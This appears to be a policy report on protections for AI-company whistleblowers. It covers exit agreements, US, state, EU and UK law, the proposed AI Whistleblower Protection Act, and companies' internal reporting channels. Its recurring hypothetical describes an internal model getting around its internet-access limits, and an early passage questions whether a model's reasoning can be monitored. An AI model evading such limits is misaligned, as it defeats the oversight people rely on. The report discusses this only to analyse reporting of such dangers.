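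The case was unusually hard to judge because whether anyone can monitor Astra's reasoning depends partly on its design, which is among OpenAI's most valuable secrets. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI questions that named two features of the design, "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", and asked what the company had done to assess their effect on oversight. A researcher who answered in any detail without permission would have helped a legislator but also disclosed a trade secret.

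Clearer rules would reduce this problem but not remove it. Anthropic announced in October that METR staff would get "employee-like access" to its systems, and told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. An Anthropic researcher therefore knows better than Korbak did what is off limits, but the exceptions include the subject he was worried about.

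### Money, visas, jobs and phones

Even without a clause that threatens vested equity, pay can discourage people from speaking. Start-up employees often accept lower salaries in exchange for equity that may be worth a great deal later, and they can't easily sell a stake in a private company. Someone who expects to earn another $1 million over the next year risks losing it by doing anything that might get them fired. Aschenbrenner said he lost his job shortly before equity worth nearly $1 million was due to vest. He said OpenAI offered to let him have it if he signed the exit papers, and he refused.

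In the United States, a foreign worker on an employer-sponsored H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. OpenAI's exit papers also gave departing employees 60 days to sign, so before May 2024 one on such a visa could have faced both deadlines at once. AI companies recruit internationally, so the visa deadline probably puts pressure on many researchers, but there is little public evidence of how often it has kept them quiet.

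Few companies train frontier models, so a researcher who falls out with one also has few others to apply to, and all of them have secrets to protect. Liguori told the BBC that people were "scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk". A critic may also keep the job but lose influence. When the 2024 letter asked companies not to punish staff who disclosed confidential risks after other routes had failed, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings. His argument for keeping secrets is a fairly good one, since a safety team that nobody trusts will learn little. Any potential whistleblower would also have to consider that loss of access.

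Some critics still find work, however. METR hired Greenblatt after OpenAI's investigators had reportedly named him as a suspected leaker. Nonprofits like METR and Redwood give safety researchers somewhere else to work, though they probably pay less than the large developers, and a researcher who moves to one no longer sees a developer's work from the inside.

Monitoring affects employees before they decide whether to speak. By January 2024, OpenAI was advertising for an "insider risk investigator", whose duties included "analyzing anomalous activities", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. The company has good reason to worry about spies. The Free Press Journal's report on the dismissals mentions that a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms was arrested a few weeks before the report was published. But tools that catch a spy copying files will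 also catch an employee collecting evidence for a regulator.

Since September 2026, OpenAI's staff have also known that investigators may ask to see their personal phones. An employee who wants advice about a safety concern can use the company's systems, where the company can read the messages, or a private app, which the company may later treat as suspicious. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is an interested party and was relaying what others told him, so this is weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. Better evidence would be hard to get because the most fearful employees are the least likely to answer a survey about it.

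## Which disclosures does the law protect?

An employee who fears retaliation can ask a lawyer whether the law would protect them. If the concern is about AI, the lawyer may well have to say no, because most whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. This was a central complaint of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter from June 2024. Its 13 signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

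- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The fourth request is the most contentious. Joshua Achiam objected to it because he thought product teams would stop trusting safety researchers. It also leaves employees to judge when other processes have failed, and the signatories thought staff should be free to go to the public until a company had an adequate anonymous process. The risks in the letter range from misinformation and inequality to human extinction, so a company that agreed to all four requests could find that they covered almost any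 product decision. A company can also later withdraw these commitments, which it can't do with a statute.

### An engineer with two complaints

The easiest way to compare the existing laws is to apply them to one case. An engineer in San Francisco maintains the servers for a large developer's newest model, which only company staff can use. She sees the model getting around the limits on its internet access and comes to believe the model is dangerous. She also learns that the company skipped a test that its published safety framework requires before a model goes into heavy internal use.

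She therefore has one complaint about a danger and another about a broken commitment. She could take them to her manager, a regulator, an external evaluator such as METR, or a journalist.

### Federal law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person, because federal protections for private-sector staff mostly apply to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing.

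Financial fraud is the best known of these. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, some other kinds of fraud, or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. They can report to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The engineer's complaint about danger doesn't qualify by itself. Her complaint about the framework might, if the company had told investors that it follows the framework and she reasonably believed that this was false and would matter to them. Few engineers know what their employer has told investors, so she would need a lawyer to find out whether she had a case.

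Anthropic's staff could not rely on section 806 until the company went public in November 2026. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies and offers double back pay and sometimes a share of the fines. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that its protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. If the engineer were fired after telling only her manager, Dodd-Frank would not protect her.

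The SEC's Rule 21F-17, by contrast, applies before anyone has reported anything. It forbids any action to impede people from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of a federal bill, points out that the SEC doesn't need to show that the agreement stopped anyone. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements was based on this rule. The rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so a company could still forbid the engineer to discuss the model with METR.

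Another federal law may give her more protection. Since 2013, it has protected employees of federal contractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", whether or not anyone has broken a law. The Employment Law Group's *Win More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (2026) explains that Congress created these protections for defence contracts and then extended them to other government contracts. Several AI developers sell to the government, and an engineer at one of them could report the danger to a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, an agency's inspector general or Congress. The company would probably argue that the danger has to be connected with its government work, and it is uncertain how a court would rule on a model that only the company's own staff use.

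None of these laws protects her if she goes to a journalist. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors who had lost their jobs after talking to a Seattle newspaper, because Sarbanes-Oxley does not list the press among those an employee may report to.

### State law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. It protects them when they report to a government agency, to a manager or to a colleague with the power to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken a state or federal law. SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the skipped test is probably a violation of state law, and section 1102.5 protects the engineer when she reports it.

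SB 53 also has whistleblower provisions, but they cover fewer people. They protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team would qualify, but an engineer who maintains servers probably would not, and contractors do not.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues note means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A safety researcher who expected a model to kill 30 people would not meet this threshold. SB 53 also protects employees who report that the developer has violated SB 53 itself, and the threshold does not apply to those reports. In practice, a Californian employee is safest if they describe the danger and also identify the part of the framework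 that the company ignored.

SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, is not on that list, although section 1102.5 would cover a report to it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform their officers and directors every quarter. Employees who suffer retaliation can ask a court for an order to stop it while their case continues, and can recover their legal fees if they win.

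New York has the broadest law of the states where developers have large offices. Since 2022 it has protected employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct causing the danger is legal.

### Europe and Britain

If the engineer worked in Paris, she could rely on the EU Whistleblower Directive, which member states have written into their national laws. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who report a breach on reasonable grounds but turn out to be wrong. That protection matters here because it is unsettled whether the AI Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally. National laws can go further, and the French one also covers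 threats to the public interest that break no law.

The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a model's developer can use it to report suspected breaches in any official EU language. They can stay anonymous, and the tool encrypts their reports and lets officials reply with questions. For the first eight months, the directive did not protect people from retaliation for using the tool to report a breach of the AI Act. An engineer at a California company can also send a report, but European employment protections would rarely bind her employer.

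The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. The engineer can go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action, usually within three months. She can do so immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the problem.

British law most readily protects reports of conduct that is legal but dangerous. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, as long as she reasonably believes that the danger is likely and that the report is in the public interest. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require anyone to have broken the law.

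A worker gets protection most easily by reporting to her employer. She is also protected if she reports to a body on an official list, as long as the subject falls within that body's responsibilities and she reasonably believes that what she says is substantially true. Britain has no AI regulator, so an engineer in London would have to choose a body such as the Health and Safety Executive. If the worker reports to anyone else, including a journalist, she must meet further conditions. For example, she must not be acting for personal gain, and it must be reasonable to go to that person. The conditions are less strict if the problem is exceptionally serious.

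The Act is useful to evaluators because, if an employer's procedure allows staff to raise concerns with an outside organisation, a report made under that procedure counts as a report to the employer. Section 43J voids any agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. This applies even to a lifelong ban on criticism, like the one in the agreement Andreas Kirsch signed at Google DeepMind in 2024.

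### Where she can take her complaints

The table assumes that her beliefs are reasonable, and that she works in the place whose law applies.

| Law | Manager | Regulator | External evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | If the company is listed and may have misled investors | The SEC, if the company may have misled investors | No | No |
| US contractor law | Possibly, for the danger | Possibly; an inspector general or Congress | No | No |
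| California, section 1102.5 | Yes, for the framework | Yes, for the framework | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | Only if her job involves safety risks | Only if her job involves safety risks | No | No |
| EU directive | Yes, for a breach of the AI Act | Yes, including the AI Office | Only if the evaluator runs the company's reporting channel | If the authorities fail to act, or in an emergency |
| Britain | Yes, for the danger | Yes, if a listed body covers the subject | Yes, if company procedure allows it; otherwise under strict conditions | Under strict conditions |

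None of the American laws in the table protects talking to an evaluator as such. This makes the evaluator column the most surprising, because an evaluator may understand the engineer's complaint better than any official would. Even if Tomek Korbak could prove that OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, that alone might not help him.

### Who has to prove what

An employee who has made a protected report must still show a link between the report and the harm that followed. Companies rarely record that they dismissed someone for whistleblowing, so the outcome often depends on who must prove the reason for the dismissal and how strong the proof must be.

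Sarbanes-Oxley, section 1102.5 and SB 53 all use a two-step test. The employee must first show that the report was probably a "contributing factor" in the company's action against them, meaning it played some part. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that employees suing under Sarbanes-Oxley don't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

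American courts use a harder test for some other claims. For example, employees who lose their jobs after complaining about discrimination must show that they would probably have kept their jobs if they had not complained.

Suppose the engineer loses her job after reporting the skipped test, and the company says it dismissed her for discussing work on an unapproved messaging app. The judge is convinced her report played some part, but thinks there is a 65% chance that the company would have dismissed her over the app alone. She loses under the harder test, because there is only a 35% chance that she would have kept her job. She wins under the two-step test, because the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That standard has no official percentage, but lawyers often put it at around 75%, which is more than the company's 65%.

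California has made the first step easier since 2024. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, the court presumes that the report was the reason unless the employer produces evidence of another one. The EU directive goes further and sets no time limit. Once the employee shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had good grounds for its action. Britain is stricter towards employees, at least in dismissal cases, where a worker wins only if the report was the sole or main reason. A British tribunal that took the same view of the evidence might well find for the company.

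### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would be the first federal law to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business that pays people to work, and would protect reports about two things.

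An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he warned OpenAI's board about foreign spies, and that warning would probably have qualified. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law related to AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

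The second half of that definition is the bill's main advance, because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a law. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would only have to act in good faith, but the bill's text also requires their belief to be reasonable.

Under the bill, the engineer could take her complaint about danger to a manager, a colleague with the power to deal with it, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. The bill does not list METR or the press. Her complaint about the framework would not be protected on its own, because SB 53 is a state law.

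If she lost her job, she would complain to the Department of Labor, which would apply the two-step test. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue and have a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and the company could not force her into private arbitration first.

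Under the bill, an employee must complain to the Department of Labor before suing. The bill borrows the procedure for that complaint from an aviation safety law, which allows only 90 days, and doesn't extend the deadline. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) contrasts the bill's six years for bringing a claim with three years under the law for federal employees, but the six years apply to lawsuits, not to the initial complaint. Unless Congress changes the text, an engineer who took four months to find a lawyer might already be too late.

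The bill has broad support. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chair of the Senate committee responsible for the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of reaching a vote.

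In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut for uncontested measures. A single lawmaker can block such an attempt, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains in covering another bill that month. Legal 500 still described Grassley's bill as pending on 5 November.

The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. In December, the defence bill was still a possible way to pass it, but other proposals were competing for inclusion, among them the chip export controls that Lau and colleagues describe.

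The FRONTIER Act could fill one of the gaps in Grassley's bill. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the act would require frontier developers to write plans for managing severe risks. If it also required them to follow those plans, the skipped test would violate federal law, and the engineer could report it under Grassley's bill without arguing about how dangerous the model was.

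### Is the bill too narrow?

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to strengthen it. They would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", because with those words an employee would have to worry about the company's response as well as the danger, and a company could point to almost any response, however superficial, as a defence. Three of these authors also co-wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues, so the two assessments are not independent.

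They slightly overstate the burden when they write that the whistleblower would have to establish both, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief. But the bill's wording creates another problem for internal reports. When the engineer first tells her manager about the danger, the company may not have had a chance to respond, so it is hard to say that it has failed to respond. Read literally, the bill might not protect the first warning, which is the one most likely to prevent harm.

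They also want to protect evaluators' staff. A METR researcher who found that a developer had misreported test results would not be protected from retaliation by that developer, because the developer does not employ them. The analysis proposes to protect anyone with written permission to use a non-public AI system. Congress and the Supreme Court have widened the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in this way before. According to Grassley and another senator, the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the act, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court extended the law to contractors' employees in 2014.

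The ban on waivers would help only people who know about it. Gitau and colleagues would therefore make it illegal even to impose a contract term that discourages protected reports, as Rule 21F-17 does for reports to the SEC. They would also treat withdrawing a visa sponsorship as retaliation, and let foreign workers stay for up to two years while their complaints are pending.

Pay is a harder problem, because courts disagree about whether lost equity counts. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court doubled only the cash, an engineer out of work for a year would get between $479,000 and $624,000. That is roughly the pay lost that year, so it would compensate the engineer for the year but do little to deter the company. It would not cover equity due in later years or a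 rise in the share price, which could be worth far more.

### The case against broader protection

Some of these proposals would have drawbacks. The 90-day presumption could help an employee who expects to be fired for poor work and makes a report just beforehand. The employer could still win by producing evidence of the poor work, but would have to defend the case. Gitau and colleagues also propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $500 million for one unlawful demotion, while the maximum fine for breaking a safety framework in California is $1 million.

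A more basic worry is that "danger" could cover everything an AI company does. If it is reasonable to believe, as Evan Hubinger does, that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, an employee could describe any new model as a danger to the public. The word "specific" is supposed to prevent this. Federal courts have interpreted the same phrase for government employees, most notably for Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, who lost her post after she told *The Washington Post* that she had too few officers to keep the public safe. The judges considered how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm was. By that test, the law would probably not protect an employee who reported a general fear about superintelligence, but one who reported that a particular model was getting round its internet limits would have a good chance of protection.

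The most controversial proposal is to protect disclosures to the press when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Gitau and colleagues call this unprecedented in the United States. That may be true for private companies, but Chambers went directly to a newspaper and eventually got her job back.

But an AI developer's secrets are more sensitive than a police chief's staffing figures. If the engineer is wrong and has told only a regulator, the harm is mostly some wasted time. If she gives a newspaper the details of how the model got out, other people may be able to use them, and nobody can take them back. That is a good reason to set stricter conditions for going to the press, as the EU and Britain do, but a weak argument against protecting reports to an evaluator that already has access to the company's secrets and a duty to keep them.

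Stronger legal protection for evaluators' own staff could leave fewer evaluators able to see anything worth reporting. Developers mostly let evaluators in voluntarily, and a cautious company might refuse access if ending it later could lead to a retaliation lawsuit. Congress could avoid this by making outside evaluation compulsory.

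## Can employees rely on companies' internal reporting channels?

Many whistleblowers first report inside their own organisation. Three-quarters of the people who won awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had done so, according to the SEC's 2021 report. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites that report in calling on developers to publish their reporting policies. An AI developer can act on a warning faster than any regulator, and it already has the logs and test results needed to check the warning. But the company also runs the channel, so employees have to judge whether it is safe before they use it.

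### One report through a sound channel

The San Francisco engineer in the earlier example sees an internal model getting around its internet limits and learns that the company skipped a test its safety framework requires. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute set out 29 criteria for whistleblowing systems, using ISO 37002, an international standard, as a benchmark. If her company's channel met the main criteria, her report might go as follows.

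She files the report on a website that does not record her identity but lets an investigator send her questions. The report goes to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the managers who skipped the test, ideally someone who answers to the board. That person confirms receipt within seven days. The channel covers breaches of the company's own framework, so nobody can close the case just because skipping the test broke no law.

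The investigator then compares the framework with the test records. This step puts the reporting employee's anonymity most at risk. If only four people knew about the missing test, their manager would know from a request for that one record that one of them had talked, so a careful investigator asks for the records of many tests at once. The investigator also needs enough technical knowledge, or a budget to hire someone who has it, to tell a missing test from a renamed one.

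The engineer hears the result within three months. If the company had run the test under another name, she is still protected because she had reasonable grounds to believe it hadn't. If she thinks the investigator got it wrong, she can appeal to a board committee. For at least a year afterwards, someone checks whether her duties or pay have suffered.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel, but not an independent recipient or an appeal.

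### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI released a three-page policy in October 2024, five months after the row over its exit agreements (OpenAI, 2024), and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025 (AIWI, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025).

| | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2025 |
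|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety reports it covers | "violations of laws, regulation, or company policies" on AI safety | Anything that "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society" | Suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives them | A manager, HR, Legal or the anonymous Integrity Line | "Compliance or through the Integrity Line", which Compliance runs | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
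| Who else may hear them | The board's Audit Committee, for "certain categories" | Senior leaders or a board committee, if Compliance escalates | The company's president, if the report concerns that officer |

Under OpenAI's first policy, an employee who thought a product launch was dangerous but lawful had to take it up with the teams responsible for the launch. The new policy lets that employee go to Compliance, which is an improvement.

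However, the procedure for these safety concerns is weaker than the one for misconduct. When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, check for conflicts of interest, interview those involved and give an update within 30 days. It makes none of these commitments for AI safety concerns. Compliance reviews them with experts to determine whether "the right decision makers" had sufficient information, a process that OpenAI says "is not considered a formal investigation". If the engineer reported the danger, Compliance could find that a senior executive had knowingly accepted it and close the matter without judging whether that choice was sound.

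Her complaint about the skipped test could count as a safety concern or as misconduct. OpenAI gives noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but lists "intentional violations" of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An engineer who finds a test missing rarely knows whether someone skipped it on purpose. The 2024 policy treated any violation of an AI safety policy as misconduct, so the new policy may offer her less on this point.

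In 2024, OpenAI forbade its staff to try to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The main text of the new policy has no such ban, but OpenAI says it has no access to the metadata that would identify the person. The new policy allows staff to report to government agencies or Congress without telling the company first. It also lists "using non-approved communication channels" as misconduct, which gives OpenAI some support in the dispute over its October 2026 dismissals.

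Anthropic's policy would suit the engineer's second complaint better than her first. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, such as the skipped test, but a model getting around its internet limits might not be one. When AIWI wrote about the policy, Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies. Reports can be anonymous and go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. That officer is also responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, so a report of noncompliance may well concern his own work. Complaints about him go to the president, who is also an executive.

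### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these three companies had published a full policy by June 2026, the date of the latest available version of AIWI's campaign page. None is known to have published one since.

In a November 2025 survey, Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had a public whistleblowing policy. It linked to Google's general code of conduct and mentioned "several internal policies that cover whistleblowing". Meta has evidently published some of its general rules, because in July 2025 the institute gave it 8 out of 10, the same score as OpenAI, for how easily people could find its policy. But Meta scored zero on every criterion specific to AI safety.

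xAI had a private policy that "only applies to xAI employees", according to its answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025). In November it added that the policy explicitly covered only violations of laws and regulations, and that staff could report to a manager, the legal department, HR or an authority. It set no deadlines. At xAI, the engineer's complaint about danger would probably fall outside the policy. The skipped test might fall within it, but only as a violation of SB 53.

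### The campaign for publication

AIWI launched its campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and legal scholars. The campaign places companies on three levels. At Level 0, a company says only that it has a whistleblowing policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, and at Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how well its reporting system works. In June 2026, OpenAI was the only one of six companies at Level 1, and none had reached Level 2. AIWI marked Anthropic "No" for Level 1, presumably because it has published only part of its policy. The levels measure only openness, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing evidence that its reporting system works badly.

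In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI co-founder Karl Koch said that one company "served us a cease-and-desist letter" over the campaign, although AIWI had offered to help it before and after the launch. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately. The Information also reported the letter. Since nobody has identified the company or published what it wrote, outsiders can't tell whether it objected to the demand for publication or to the way AIWI had contacted its staff.

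### Two outside assessments

AIWI compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with Transparency International's guidelines and the EU Whistleblower Directive, and asked specialists to review the analysis. One of them was Wim Vandekerckhove, who convened the group behind ISO 37002. AIWI discussed the results with OpenAI's leaders, who said they were already revising the policy. AIWI's preliminary review, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), found that the new version fully or partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier developer.

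AIWI's remaining criticisms are serious. The policy offers no appeal and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. It doesn't make clear how independent Compliance is from Legal and HR, or whether an employee could enforce the promise not to retaliate in court. AIWI praised the new deadlines without mentioning that they appear only in the procedure for misconduct.

The Future of Life Institute covered more companies in less depth. In July 2025 it scored seven companies from 0 to 10 on each of its 29 criteria, averaged the scores within each of five groups, and then averaged the five results. OpenAI scored highest (3.56), followed by Anthropic and Meta (2.44 each), xAI (2.32) and Google DeepMind (1.54). DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, scored zero. The ISO 37002 standard scored 8.35.

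That comparison needs an adjustment because the institute did not score the standard on the AI safety group. Without that group, OpenAI scores about 3.4, Meta 3, Anthropic 1.9, Google DeepMind 1.8 and xAI 1.4. Meta's general system then comes close to OpenAI's, while xAI falls well behind because it earned more than half its points in the AI safety group. All these scores predate Anthropic's published policy and OpenAI's revision. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F, but these newer grades cover governance and accountability as a whole.

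Some companies seem to have overstated their protections in the institute's November survey. The institute asked whether companies protect staff who go to outsiders, including regulators, journalists and civil-society groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the strongest answer, "Full", but mentioned only government agencies in its explanatory note.

Google DeepMind told the institute that its contracts limited only public disclosure and left reports to regulators "explicitly unrestricted". Yet Andreas Kirsch says the lifelong ban in his 2024 agreement makes no exception for protected disclosures, though one may appear elsewhere in the document. Google DeepMind also claimed the best deadlines on the survey's list, with a final outcome within 90 days and a right to go to regulators if the company misses a deadline. Outsiders can't check these deadlines without seeing the internal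 policies.

### A good policy and a working one

OpenAI says it opened its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024. It had not yet published a reporting policy, and its restrictive exit agreements were still in force. An employee deciding whether to trust the line would have had good reason to look at those agreements too.

AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggest that many do not know or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took training on internal whistleblowing, which would deter the people who needed it. AIWI gives no figures for how common these experiences are, and people who answer a whistleblowing group's questions may be more worried than their colleagues.

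Outcome figures would be better evidence, but none of the six companies in the campaign publishes how many reports it receives, how many it upholds or how many people allege retaliation. Anthropic has come closest by committing to internal and external reviews of compliance with its policy and, according to AIWI, informally sharing information about the use of its reporting system in a review with METR. Publishing such figures need not reveal trade secrets. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies that AIWI cites, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

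Readers would have to interpret the figures carefully, because a small number of reports can mean either that a company has few problems or that its staff are afraid to report them. Suppose staff at one company report 10% of its 100 problems, while staff at another report 60% of its 50. The first company receives 10 reports and the second receives 30, even though the second has half as many problems.

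A 2020 study by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch supports the more favourable reading of high numbers of reports. They analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to AIWI, companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reporting and break fewer laws, so this doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. It is also unclear how well the result applies to AI, because an investigator can usually establish whether someone faked an invoice, but experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous even after seeing all the evidence.

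Research on retaliation is less encouraging, though one common statistic sounds worse than it is. AIWI writes that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involve people who first reported internally. How alarming that is depends on what share of all whistleblowers report internally first. Suppose 100 people report wrongdoing and 20 suffer retaliation, 19 of whom had reported internally first. If 75 of the 100 had reported internally first, their risk was about 25%, against 4% for the others. If 95 had, the risk was 20% for both groups. We can't get the actual share from the SEC's three-quarters figure, because it counts only people who won awards and leaves out everyone who never went to the SEC.

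An internal report alerts the employer immediately, a risk that a confidential report to a regulator may avoid. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, advises insiders to be especially wary when company lawyers handle reports, because those lawyers must act in the company's interest. AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern internally, even at OpenAI, whose published policy it rates highest.

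## How reliable and how complete is information from whistleblowers?

Insiders with legal protection and a good internal channel may still say nothing, and those who do speak may be wrong. There are too few AI cases to measure how often either happens. The record on corporate fraud is much longer, and researchers have used it to identify who exposed hundreds of scandals.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

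Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with at least $750 million in assets, including Enron and WorldCom. They drew these from 2,171 securities lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004, leaving out cases that judges had dismissed, cases that settled for under $3 million, and a few other kinds. For each one, they searched about 800 news articles to find who had started the chain of events that exposed it. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

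Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152 (17%), more than any other group. Analysts, journalists, industry regulators and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) each exposed 13% to 15%, auditors 11% and the SEC 7%.

Employees therefore did better than the professionals whose job was to catch fraud, but they still exposed only about one case in six. Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing. If so, employees who knew about a fraud usually didn't speak up, and someone else exposed it. The employees' true share may be somewhat higher, because some of the journalists and short sellers may have had secret tips from staff. But the sample leaves out every fraud that nobody exposed.

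Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%) but only 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14%). The healthcare sample is small, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry.

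Rewards could also attract false claims. To test this, Dyck and colleagues compared the shares of the original lawsuits that their filters had removed, and found a smaller share in healthcare (13 of 30) than elsewhere (272 of 471). (The paper gives the healthcare share as 37%, but its counts make it 43%.) This is only indirect reassurance, because a weak shareholder lawsuit is different from a false tip from an employee.

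Employees who spoke up often suffered serious consequences. In 14 of the 17 cases with a named employee, that person lost their job, resigned or lost much of their responsibility. Not all of this was retaliation, since the 14 include a chief executive who resigned after forcing his own company to reveal its problems, and a HealthSouth vice president who received a 27-month sentence. But one man moved between five towns in the next ten years, and another man's lawyer said his client would "never get a job in Corporate America again". Successful claimants under the False Claims Act collected $46.7 million on average, but that average comes from three cases, two of which involved the same executive. Such cases could take five or ten years.

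Employees exposed 18% of the externally detected frauds before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave whistleblowers legal protection, and 13% afterwards. This doesn't prove that protection fails, because only 38 of the cases came after the act and the auditors' share had quadrupled, which reduced the other groups' shares. One explanation the researchers offer is that the law protects a whistleblower's current job but does little to prevent ostracism or harm to their later career. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have the same limitation.

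### What carries over to AI

Employees have an advantage in detecting fraud because they come across the facts in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to go looking. That advantage is probably larger in AI. Short sellers and analysts study listed companies, and Anthropic was not listed until November 2026. American industry regulators don't inspect developers' test records, and no auditor has to approve a system card the way accountants approve financial statements. An AI safety problem that employees keep quiet about is therefore less likely than fraud to come out some other way.

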